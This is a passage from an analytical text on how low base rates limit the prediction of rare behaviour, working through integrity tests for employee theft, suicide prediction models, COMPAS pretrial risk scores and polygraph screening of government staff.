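OTA found five studies that compared overt test results with theft detected later, or something close to it, among people hired regardless of their scores. Employers normally hire only those who pass, which removes low scorers from the data and weakens the correlation. In one of Allred's invented groups, the validity drops from 0.52 to 0.28 when only workers who scored above 20 out of 50 remain. The five studies avoid this problem and also include the later conduct of people who failed.

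| Study | Hired | Caught | Caught among those who failed | Caught among those who passed | Phi | Highest possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 17 | 16 of 238 (6.7%) | 1 of 241 (0.4%) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3,790 | 91 | 75 of 2,220 (3.4%) | 16 of 1,570 (1.0%) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 527 | 33 | 28 of 354 (7.9%) | 5 of 173 (2.9%) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 61 | 6 | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 3 of 50 (6.0%) | 0.27 | 0.70 |
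| 5 | 801 | 21 | 11 of 329 (3.3%) | 10 of 472 (2.1%) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In all five studies, employers caught a larger share of those who failed than of those who passed. The gap in Study 5 is small enough to be chance, and Study 4 includes only six people who were caught, some of whom may have mishandled cash without stealing it.

Study 2 is by far the largest. The employer dismissed 91 of its 3,790 new employees for dishonesty.

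| | Caught | Not caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 75 | 2,145 | 2,220 |
| Passed the test | 16 | 1,554 | 1,570 |
| Total | 91 | 3,699 | 3,790 |

If we treat everyone not caught as honest for the moment, the test has a sensitivity of 82% (75 of 91) and a false-positive rate of 58% (2,145 of 3,699). A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so it is very weak evidence against any one person. It raises the chance that an employee is a thief from 2.4% to 3.4%. The test produces about 29 false positives for each thief it flags.

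The correlation is

(75 × 1,554 − 2,145 × 16) / √(2,220 × 1,570 × 91 × 3,699) = 0.076.

People who failed the test were more than three times as likely to be caught stealing as those who passed. Squaring the coefficient can make the test look useless, because it implies that the test explains only 0.6% of the variation in theft. With these totals, the coefficient could not have exceeded 0.13, and the Taylor-Russell model reproduces the whole table if the underlying validity is about 0.29.

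That fit is not evidence for the normal curve. Once its row and column totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, so some value of r will always match it. Testing the assumption would require the employees' full scores, which would show whether the share caught rises towards the bottom of the scale as the curve predicts.

If the employer had hired only people who passed the test, it would have needed about 9,150 applicants to fill 3,790 jobs. About 39 of those hires would have been caught stealing instead of 91, a fall of 58%. But the employer would have rejected about 5,360 people, 5,180 of whom would never have been caught stealing. Reducing the number of hires caught stealing by one would have taken roughly 100 rejections.

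OTA reported that, across all five studies, at least 94% of those who passed were never caught, and neither were 73% to 97% of those who failed. The first figure is less impressive when compared with the rate for the whole workforce. In Study 2, 99.0% of those who passed were never caught, but so were 97.6% of all employees. One passage in the report mistakenly describes the 94% as people correctly identified "as thieves", although the figure refers to people who passed the tests.

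False positives make up a smaller share of the people who fail when the outcome is common. In another study that OTA describes, a hotel employer hired 169 applicants regardless of score and later dismissed or otherwise lost about half of them. Of the 53 who had failed the test, 37 (70%) left and so counted as "offenders" in the study's sense, compared with 49 of the 116 who had passed (42%). Phi is 0.26, more than three times the figure in Study 2. But people lose or leave jobs for many reasons, so this outcome includes many departures that had nothing to do with honesty.

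### Thieves who were never caught

Test publishers objected that many of the supposed false positives were probably thieves who got away with it. A survey of more than 9,000 employees, summarised in the same report, gives this objection some support. Among retail employees, 35% admitted to a property offence. Most of these had only misused a staff discount, but 6.6% admitted taking merchandise, well above the 2.4% whom the employer in Study 2 caught.

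Undetected theft can make a test look worse or better than it is. OTA pointed out that the true correlation is higher than the observed one if uncaught thieves score like caught ones, but could be higher, lower or the same if the people who do well on the test are also the best at avoiding detection. We can calculate the size of the effect for Study 2 by assuming that 6.6% of the workforce stole, which makes 250 thieves, 91 caught and 159 not.

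| How the 159 uncaught thieves scored | Thieves among those who failed | Thieves among those who passed | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the caught thieves (82% failed) | 206 of 2,220 (9.3%) | 44 of 1,570 (2.8%) | 0.13 |
| Like the employees not caught (58% failed) | 167 of 2,220 (7.5%) | 83 of 1,570 (5.3%) | 0.04 |
| All passed | 75 of 2,220 (3.4%) | 175 of 1,570 (11.1%) | −0.15 |

The last row is an extreme case, but the study doesn't rule it out. A careful thief may well know how an employer wants applicants to answer the question about taking small items home. The test would then select for thieves who are good at concealment.

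Even in the first row, which is the most favourable to the publishers, 91% of those who failed are innocent. That share falls to about half only if we count as guilty everyone who would admit to any property offence, including misuse of a discount, and assume that they all score like the caught thieves. The test would then be much more accurate, but at detecting misconduct that matters much less to the employer.

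### Who did the research

The test's publisher conducted each of the five studies. According to OTA, people connected with the publishers did nearly all the research on integrity tests, partly because the companies keep their scoring keys secret. Publishers also gave OTA many unpublished studies on the condition that it not report their results. Two independent review teams were cautiously optimistic about the tests, but one warned that without outside research nobody could answer the suspicion that publishers released only their successes. OTA concluded that the evidence neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonesty.

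Publishers also reported that stock losses fell after shops introduced the tests. Most of those studies had no proper control group. In one, the largest fall came within two months of the change, before the shops could have replaced more than a few of their staff, so the new hires can hardly have caused it.

### What the meta-analyses found

In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) pooled 665 validity coefficients from samples totalling 576,464 people. They contacted all the known publishers and obtained many unpublished results. In 122 cases no correlation was reported, so they calculated phi from the publisher's figures and then corrected it to estimate the correlation on continuous scales. Such a correction makes a large difference when the outcome is rare. Study 2 yields 0.08 without one and about 0.29 with one.

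The pooled validity depended heavily on what the researchers were predicting and how they measured it. The estimates most relevant to hiring come from studies that tested applicants and later measured their conduct without relying on their own admissions. For a broad range of misconduct, including absence and disciplinary trouble, Ones and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the estimate for overt tests was 0.13. The researchers suspected that unreliable theft records had lowered this estimate, but calculated that correcting for even very unreliable records would raise it only to about 0.20. They concluded that the tests measure general conscientiousness more than any specific tendency to steal.

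Studies that tested existing staff and measured their conduct at the same time gave much higher validity estimates. For overt tests and broad misconduct, their corrected estimate was 0.94, compared with 0.39 from studies that followed applicants over time. An employer shown a very high validity should first ask which design produced it.

Ones and colleagues also checked for publication bias and found almost no difference between published and unpublished coefficients. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the unpublished results came mostly from the test publishers, and the comparison cannot detect studies that a publisher never handed over.

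Twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met professional standards for test validation, with similar numbers from test publishers and outsiders. The corrected validity for misconduct was 0.32 overall. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the measure was employers' records and 0.11 when it was reports by other people. Self-reports may exaggerate validity, because someone who admits to tolerant views about theft on the test is probably also more willing to admit having stolen. Records may understate it because they omit undetected misconduct. For job performance, the corrected validity was 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others.

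The result started a dispute in the same journal. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted scales that were not integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) attributed the new analysis's cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues stood by their findings in their reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the two meta-analyses and judged that neither the choice of studies nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain the difference. Neither team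 had documented every coefficient it used, so the cause was impossible to establish.

Sackett and colleagues argued in 2023 that many earlier meta-analyses had overcorrected for the missing low scorers by applying adjustments derived from studies of applicants to studies of existing staff. Their estimate of the validity of integrity tests is 0.31, compared with 0.41 in an influential 1998 summary. That estimate is for job performance, not misconduct, and validity varies so much between workplaces that it would be below 0.05 in about one in ten. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled data on 49,350 people to study how psychopathy relates to behaviour at work. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) combines meta-analyses covering more than 850,000 participants and finds that most of the power to predict aggression,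 theft, dishonesty and similar conduct comes from combinations of personality traits. Samples of that size give precise averages for common misbehaviour, but they cannot validate a test for an act that almost none of the participants committed.

### How much the disputed figures matter

The Taylor-Russell model can convert the competing estimates into hiring errors. The next table applies each estimate to the same hypothetical employer, which accepts half of an applicant pool in which 5% would offend.

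| Estimate | Validity | Fall in offenders hired | Harmless share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues: theft, overt tests | 0.13 | 21% | 94% |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues: employers' records | 0.15 | 25% | 94% |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues: all misconduct | 0.32 | 51% | 92% |
| Ones and colleagues: broad misconduct, overt tests | 0.39 | 61% | 92% |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues: self-reports | 0.42 | 65% | 92% |

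The test removes either a fifth or nearly two-thirds of the offenders, depending on the estimate, so the dispute matters to the employer. The choice of estimate makes almost no difference to the people the test rejects.

Ones and colleagues answered the complaint about rejected honest applicants by arguing that OTA had implicitly compared the test with hiring everyone, which an employer with more applicants than jobs cannot do. Such an employer has to reject someone, and any valid test rejects fewer good people than random selection would. This is correct when the number of jobs is fixed, but at low base rates the gain is small. In the first table, at the 95% success rate, random selection rejects 4,750 harmless applicants and the test rejects 4,630. Random selection also spreads rejections across applicants, whereas a reliable test, as OTA observed, could lead one employer after another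 to reject the same honest people. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* (1993) argued in a related exchange.

The defence also requires a shortage of jobs. In the studies available to OTA, between 30% and 60% of people who took an integrity test fell below the cutoff. A shop with 100 applicants for 90 vacancies would leave posts empty if it rejected that many, and the test would cause most of the rejections. The defence fails when an organisation tests its existing staff, because no one would have lost a job without the test.

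## Predicting suicide and violence in patients and defendants

Few employers see enough grave misconduct to check whether a test predicts it. Researchers can more easily check tests for suicide risk, because hospitals hold records on millions of psychiatric patients and death registers show which of them later died by suicide, whether or not a test had flagged them. In these studies, patients who die by suicide take the place of offenders in the calculation.

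### Rosen's warning and Pokorny's follow-up study

Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), published a year before his paper with Meehl, used suicide to explain why infrequent events are hard to predict. Rosen argued that the same limits apply to any other rare behaviour.

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny later studied the problem in 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital, and described the study in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). Researchers rated the patients on a wide range of scales, including most of the measures that earlier studies had linked to suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) gives the results after five years.

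| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The ratings were informative, since flagged patients died by suicide at four times the rate of the others. But with a sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 16%, the likelihood ratio was only 2.7. A flag raised the chance of suicide from 1.4% to 3.7%, so there were 26 false positives for each correct flag. More than half the suicides were among unflagged patients. The ratings also fell far short of Meehl and Rosen's condition, because they classified 83% of patients correctly, while clearing everyone would have classified 98.6% correctly.

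Pokorny tried to predict suicide with single questions, combined scores and weighted formulas. Many items correlated with later suicide, but every method missed many cases and produced too many false positives to be workable. He would have accepted a test that missed half the suicides if it produced no false positives, but not one that labeled up to a quarter of all patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% would kill themselves.

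Prediction was worse in a later study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders. According to Nielssen and colleagues, none of the 46 patients who died by suicide had been in the study's high-risk group.

### Whether more data and better models helped

Later researchers had far more data than Pokorny, who had 67 suicides to learn from, and more powerful statistical methods. A US Army study, which Nielssen and colleagues also describe, applied machine learning to detailed personnel records covering 53,769 psychiatric admissions of soldiers. The 5% of admissions with the highest predicted risk were followed by 36 suicides within a year, slightly more than half the total.

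*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) reported a model built from US health records. The top-scoring 5% of visits to mental health specialists accounted for 48% of suicide deaths over the next 90 days. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) compared a similar model with much more elaborate ones, using 25.8 million visits.

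The next table sets these studies beside Pokorny's. Some of the figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Patients | Follow-up | Share flagged | Base rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokorny's veterans | 5 years | 17% | 1.4% | 45% | 2.7 | 3.7% |
| Soldiers after psychiatric admission | 1 year | 5% | 0.13% | 53% | 11 | 1.3% |
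| Mental health visits, 2018 model | 90 days | 5% | 0.03% | 48% | 10 | 0.26% |
| Mental health visits, most elaborate 2023 model | 90 days | 1% | 0.02% | 14% | 13 | 0.3% |

The likelihood ratio rose partly because cutoffs became stricter, but the newer models are also better at distinguishing patients who die by suicide from those who don't. Pokorny's counts imply an accuracy index, A, of about 0.73 if scores follow bell curves, and the 2018 model reached 0.86. The predictive value still fell, because the base rate fell by more than the likelihood ratio rose. Only one in 385 of the visits the 2018 model flagged was followed by a suicide within 90 days.

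Much of the fall in the base rate comes from shorter follow-up. Hospitals have good reason to want short-term predictions, because a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the patient's risk over the next few days or weeks.

Shortreed and colleagues tested whether more complex models predict suicidal behaviour better. Their simpler model used about 100 predictors. The complex models used about 1,500, including the timing and frequency of diagnoses and prescriptions over five years, and combined several kinds of machine learning. For suicide deaths after specialist visits, A rose from 0.823 with the simpler model to 0.837 with the complex one. At the cutoff that flagged the top 1% of visits, however, the simpler model caught 15.3% of the deaths and the complex one 13.6%, a difference well within chance. For suicide attempts, which are far more common, sensitivity rose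 from 16.0% to 18.2%. The comparison may slightly favour the simpler model, because some of the visits used to test it may also have been used to train it.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain that larger databases help less than one might expect because a rare outcome supplies few cases to learn from, even in a large database. At a base rate of 1%, researchers need more than 14,000 people to reliably detect a single risk factor that doubles the risk and affects one person in ten. One machine-learning study examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 cases. The largest databases also tend to record broad demographic and clinical facts but omit the short-term changes in mood and behaviour that may precede a suicide.

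### What the systematic reviews found

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies of more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most of them, no more than 1% of flagged patients died by suicide.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 studies. The table gives its estimates from studies that followed a whole group of patients.

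| Outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.7% | 45% | 5% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 2.1% | 46% | 5% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Either | 1.6% | 46% | 7% | 6.5 | 9% |

The 6% for suicide depends on a base rate of 0.7%, about 30 times the 90-day rate in the US health records. Spittal and colleagues calculated what share of flags would be correct in other populations, given a likelihood ratio of 10. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, 0.1% of flags would be correct. Among people who had recently left hospital after harming themselves, 17% of flags for suicide within a year would be correct, as would 66% of flags for further self-harm.

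Studies that compare known cases with selected controls can make an algorithm's flags look far more reliable than they would be at the usual base rate. One study in the review tested an algorithm on 600 children from emergency departments, 47% of whom were self-harm cases, and 90% of the algorithm's flags were correct. Its likelihood ratio was 10.4, similar to the others in the review. At the pooled base rate for self-harm, about 18% of its flags would be correct.

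Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk scales and not accurate enough for screening or for choosing whom to treat. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new groups of patients. In those tests the median A was 0.81, similar to prediction models in other areas of medicine, and the reviewers identified five models that performed well. They called pessimism about suicide prediction "not evidence-based". But they rated every development study at high risk of bias, and the only two validations they rated low-risk were of OxMIS, a model that one of the reviewers, Fazel, had helped to develop. They also found no advantage for models with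 very many predictors, as the median A in development was 0.82 with or without them.

The two reviews disagree more about which measures matter than about the figures themselves. Seyedsalehi and colleagues relied mainly on A, while Spittal and colleagues gave more weight to sensitivity and predictive value.

### COMPAS and the "Likelihood Ratio Wall"

The same arithmetic applies when courts try to predict violence. Many US courts give judges a computer-generated risk score to help them decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examined one such score, COMPAS, using published records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rated as high-risk 39.6% of the defendants who later reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3.

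In that group, 17.3% reoffended violently, under a broad definition. Pollanen puts the usual rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% and applies the same likelihood ratio to those rates.

| Base rate | Flags that are correct | People detained per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward County) | 47% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 8% | 12.5 |

The figures in the last column hold only if courts detain everyone flagged and detention prevents the offence. Because of sampling error in the likelihood ratio, the 8% in the bottom row could be anywhere from 6% to 11%.

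Pollanen argues that this limit is structural. At a 3% base rate, a flag needs a likelihood ratio above 32 to be more likely right than wrong, and Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. Developers often respond to poor predictions by recalibrating, which means changing the probability attached to each score to match observed outcomes. This might lower a defendant's stated risk from 30% to 12%, but the defendants stay in the same order. If the cutoff is adjusted to match, the tool flags the same people and its likelihood ratio does not change.

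Unequal policing can lower the limit further. If police watch one group more closely, its harmless members collect more arrests and other recorded risk factors, so those factors are weaker evidence against them, as flags were against constant travellers in Pollanen's surveillance model. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false-positive rate. These figures fit the pattern but do not establish that policing caused the differences.

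### How structural the limit is

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only how high the likelihood ratio must be. Pollanen's claim that no tool can reach that ratio is empirical and rests on the record of current tools, which rely mainly on criminal histories.

Pollanen acknowledges that an extreme enough cutoff could reach the required likelihood ratio of 32, but it would miss most violent offenders. If scores follow bell curves and the area under the ROC curve is 0.70, which is typical for these tools, that cutoff would catch only about one violent offender in 50,000.

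Real scores need not follow bell curves, and some of the suicide models do much better at strict cutoffs. One model in Spittal and colleagues' review had a likelihood ratio of 62 while identifying 7% of self-harm cases among general hospital patients, and another had a ratio of about 100 while identifying 8% of suicides in Quebec. Models using health records can apparently identify a small group at very high risk, and models using criminal records might too. A third model in the review had a likelihood ratio above 850 for suicide after mental health visits, but it had probably memorised cases in its training data, since other models of similar visits reach only 10 to 13.

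A likelihood ratio measured on one outcome may also not apply to a rarer and graver one. In Shortreed and colleagues' data, the rarer outcome was harder to predict. At the strictest cutoff, the elaborate model had a likelihood ratio of about 19 for suicide attempts and 13 for suicide deaths. Under the normal curve used for hiring tests, the rarer outcome would instead be easier to predict. If the ratio for COMPAS doubled to 8.6, 15% of flags would be correct at a 2% base rate.

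The 3% base rate may be too low, because researchers can observe only the defendants whom judges released. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection, but answers that even double that rate, 6%, would require a likelihood ratio of about 16.

More seriously, the projections treat the flag as the only evidence about a defendant. If independent evidence, such as a credible threat against a witness, had already put the chance of violence at 30%, the COMPAS flag would raise it to 65%. A judge cannot treat a long criminal record as independent evidence, though, because the score already includes it.

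The limit therefore holds for a screen that uses today's records, has to catch a substantial share of offenders and is used on its own. Better information could change the limit, but recalibrating the same scores could not.

### When a low predictive value is good enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that how high a predictive value must be depends on how the prediction is used. If a flag does the patient no harm and leads to help with other benefits, a screen can be acceptable even when most of its flags are false.

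An economic study of US primary care assessed two interventions for patients flagged as at risk of suicide. The first was a safety plan, in which patient and clinician agree what to do in a crisis, with follow-up telephone calls. It would be worth its cost if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. For the second, cognitive behavioural therapy, the threshold was 0.2%. The 2018 model's 0.26% exceeds both thresholds, but it comes from specialist clinics, whose patients differ from those in primary care.

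People whom a suicide classification model wrongly flags may still need help. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* followed Norwegian adolescents and found that those a model had wrongly flagged were three to seven times as likely to later make a first suicide attempt as those it had correctly cleared. The difference was larger with stricter cutoffs.

Nielssen and colleagues accept that help for flagged patients must be effective and harmless, but ask why a hospital would then deny it to everyone else. About half of suicides occur among patients classed as low risk, so they recommend good care for all patients, with safer wards and follow-up after discharge. Their argument is persuasive for telephone calls, which cost little, but less so for therapists' time, which is scarce. A hospital that doesn't use a model still has to choose which patients get that time,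 and Shortreed and colleagues report that clinicians using traditional risk factors identify at-risk patients hardly better than chance.

It is unknown whether using these predictions saves lives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had measured how using a suicide prediction model affects patients. *Suicide prediction models* (2019) concluded that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. It recommended judging them by their net benefit for a specific decision, but found that this could not be done because there was too little evidence about which preventive treatments work. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports critics' fear that a clinician will take a low score as reassurance and withhold treatment from someone who needs it.

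### When the response is detention or dismissal

The defence of a low predictive value depends on a false flag doing the person little harm. A patient who gets an unnecessary telephone call loses a few minutes and may be glad of it. A defendant who is wrongly detained may lose a job or a home and gains nothing. At a 2% base rate, a court that relied on the COMPAS label would detain about 11 harmless people for each violent one.

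Shortreed and colleagues favour using their models to guide low-risk help, but say the models' predictive values are too low to justify using them for coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds. Nielssen and colleagues go further and argue that assessed risk alone is never enough reason to detain a patient. They would require other grounds, such as the patient's inability to recognise the potential benefit of treatment.

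The US Bail Reform Act requires clear and convincing evidence to detain a defendant as dangerous. In a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges put that standard at a probability of about 75% on average. At a 2% base rate, a flag alone would need a likelihood ratio of 147 to reach it. Pollanen offers the figure as an analogy, because courts do not state dangerousness as a probability.

At a 2% base rate, defendants with the COMPAS label are about six times as likely to be violent as those without it, so the tool chooses whom to detain better than chance. Ones and colleagues defended hiring tests on similar grounds, pointing out that an employer with too few jobs has to reject someone. That defense doesn't apply to courts in the same way, because they don't have to jail a fixed number of defendants and can release more of them when they doubt the evidence.

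The same objection applies to an employer that dismisses staff because a test flagged them. If the test were as accurate as COMPAS and 2% of employees were offenders, the employer would dismiss about 11 harmless people for each offender and still keep 60% of the offenders. Employers can often also use Nielssen and colleagues' alternative of protecting everyone. A company worried about fraud can require two signatures on every large payment. No one loses a job, and the rule also guards against offenders the test missed.

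## Polygraph screening of government employees

Researchers can eventually check predictions about patients and defendants against death registers and arrest records, but an agency that uses the polygraph to look for spies among its staff rarely learns which results were wrong. It may never learn that someone who passed was a spy, and it can seldom prove that someone who failed was not. Even so, the National Research Council counted 11 federal agencies that screened employees this way in its 2003 review of the evidence.

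According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 briefing for Congress, a polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to relevant questions, such as whether the examinee has had secret contacts with a foreign power, with reactions to comparison questions. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions counts as a sign of deception. But fear of a false accusation can produce the same reaction, and no response the polygraph records is unique to lying.

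### The 1983 and 2003 reviews

In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found too little evidence to establish that polygraph screening was scientifically valid. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA also thought that no single figure could describe the polygraph's validity, because examinations differ in their purpose, questions, examiners and examinees. The CIA defended its screening by citing classified research, which OTA did not review. OTA found that the National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted during the examination than about the test results.

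The Department of Energy commissioned the National Research Council's review in 2000, while some scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories were protesting a new screening programme. The council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All of them concerned specific incidents, and most used mock crimes in which, for example, some volunteers commit a staged theft and then deny it.

The council calculated a median accuracy index, A, of 0.86 for the 50 laboratory studies, which included 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median was 0.89 for seven field studies, which drew on 582 tests from the files of police and polygraph examiners. The middle half of all the estimates lay between 0.81 and 0.91. These figures are well above chance, but results varied widely between studies. At cutoffs that flagged about 10% of truthful people,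 the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. Accuracy had not improved over the years, and if anything it was slightly lower in the later studies.

The council believed that even these estimates were too high for real criminal investigations. In the laboratory, everyone knows what the lie is about, the test follows soon after the act, and the examiners are unusually well trained. Field studies often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, which can hide the test's errors. Suppose the police interrogate every suspect who fails and release every suspect who passes. A guilty suspect who fails may confess, and researchers then count his test as correct. If he passes, nobody confirms his guilt, so the researchers never learn of the error.

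Examiners in the field also usually know something about the case before they start. If the evidence already points to a suspect, that knowledge can influence how they run the test and read the charts. The result may then be correct partly because of that evidence.

### From mock crimes to screening

Broad screening questions leave examinees unsure what counts as a truthful answer. According to the council, they also weaken the comparison on which the test depends. In a theft investigation, the relevant question is about one act, while the comparison questions are about past conduct in general. In screening, both kinds of question are general, so a liar's reactions to them may differ less.

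Only a few studies imitated screening. One, by the Defense Department's polygraph institute, tested the format that the Energy Department used and found an A of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85% and a false-positive rate of about 22%. But the study's design made the test look more accurate than it was. Volunteers playing spies had to confess as soon as an examiner accused them, so if an accused volunteer did not confess, the examiner knew that the flag was false and could look for an innocent explanation of the reaction. The researchers removed some of these falsely flagged volunteers from the results, but nobody looked for reasons to remove correctly flagged ones.

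In another experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport in the 1990s. It yielded an A of 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the estimates, and did not meet the council's minimum quality standard. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are much easier to check than espionage.

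Some studies also found that examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. This matters because examiners often follow up on the question that produced the reaction. A spy who reacts to a question about mishandled documents might satisfy the examiner by admitting to leaving a safe open, and so go undetected.

There is little evidence on whether innocent members of different groups fail equally often. The council found one study of 375 tests, which showed no significant difference in accuracy between black and white examinees. The same study mentioned a larger set of training examinations in which truthful black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones, but no report on those data was available.

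### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The table shows how the council's hypothetical test, with an optimistic A of 0.90, would perform at three cutoffs when screening the 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The last two columns are calculated from the council's counts.

| Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
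|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 5 | 5 | 340 | 68 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 | 1 in 1,250 |

The cutoff in the top row flags 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 5. Investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies, and two other spies would still have passed.

The strictest cutoff gives investigators only 41 people to examine, but eight of the ten spies pass. The intermediate cutoff catches three more spies and flags about 300 more innocent people. Catching another three spies means flagging nearly 1,260 more innocent people, because the cutoff is then in the range where most loyal employees score.

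A less accurate test would flag many more innocent employees than the top row shows. To catch eight of the ten spies, a test with an A of 0.80, close to the figure from the airport study, would flag about 3,600 innocent employees, and one with an A of 0.70 would flag about 5,070, more than half the workforce.

The council concluded that polygraph screening at the Energy Department's laboratories offered an "unacceptable choice" between flagging too many loyal employees and leaving too many serious threats undetected. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for any federal agency to rely on for employee screening, but accepted that the test can help in investigating a specific incident.

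### Why the base rate matters most

An appendix to the review, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, repeats the calculation for other accuracy levels and base rates. The next table gives the false positive index when one person in 1,000 is an offender.

| Share of offenders caught | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 50% | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |
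| 20% | 20 | 104 | 240 | 370 |

(The top-left figure is 208 instead of 200 because the table of spies rounds the false-positive rate down to 16%.)

The worst figure in the table is 37 times the best. If half the examinees are guilty, every figure falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the worst drops to 0.74. A poor test used on likely suspects therefore produces far fewer false flags per offender than a good test used on a loyal workforce. Even if only one examinee in ten is guilty, the poorest test at its loosest cutoff has an index of 6.7, compared with 20 when the best test is used on the workforce at its strictest cutoff.

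The council called the base rate by far the most important of the three factors. This is true over the ranges it considered because the base rate varies much more than the other factors, from about one in two among criminal suspects to perhaps one in many thousands among cleared staff. Over smaller ranges, the cutoff can matter as much. With an A of 0.90, raising the base rate from 0.1% to 1% divides the index by ten, and so does changing the cutoff from one that catches 80% of spies to one that catches 20%. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the true number were ten, the base rate would be a tenth of the one in the table, and every figure would be ten times as high.

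An agency can raise the base rate among the employees it tests by testing people whom other evidence already makes suspect. The council also described situations between screening an ordinary workforce and testing a group of suspects. In late 2001, US forces in Afghanistan held hundreds of detainees, and a sizeable proportion of them may have been members of al-Qaeda. The base rate was therefore much higher than among laboratory staff, and examiners could ask about details that few outsiders would recognise, such as the layout of training camps. The council thought the balance of errors might be acceptable there, but it did not recommend the test outright, and language and cultural differences could still reduce accuracy.

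### What a low failure rate implies

Two federal agencies reported significant or unresolved results from only a small share of their polygraph tests. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%, produced significant reactions or substantive information. The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after discovering that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, had spied for Moscow. Its director said in 2002 that fewer than 1% still had unresolved results.

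At such low rates, most innocent people pass, but so would most spies. In its notes, the council calculated how many serious offenders a test would catch if it flagged so few people.

| Share of all examinees flagged | Offenders caught if A = 0.90 | If A = 0.80 | If A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| 1% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

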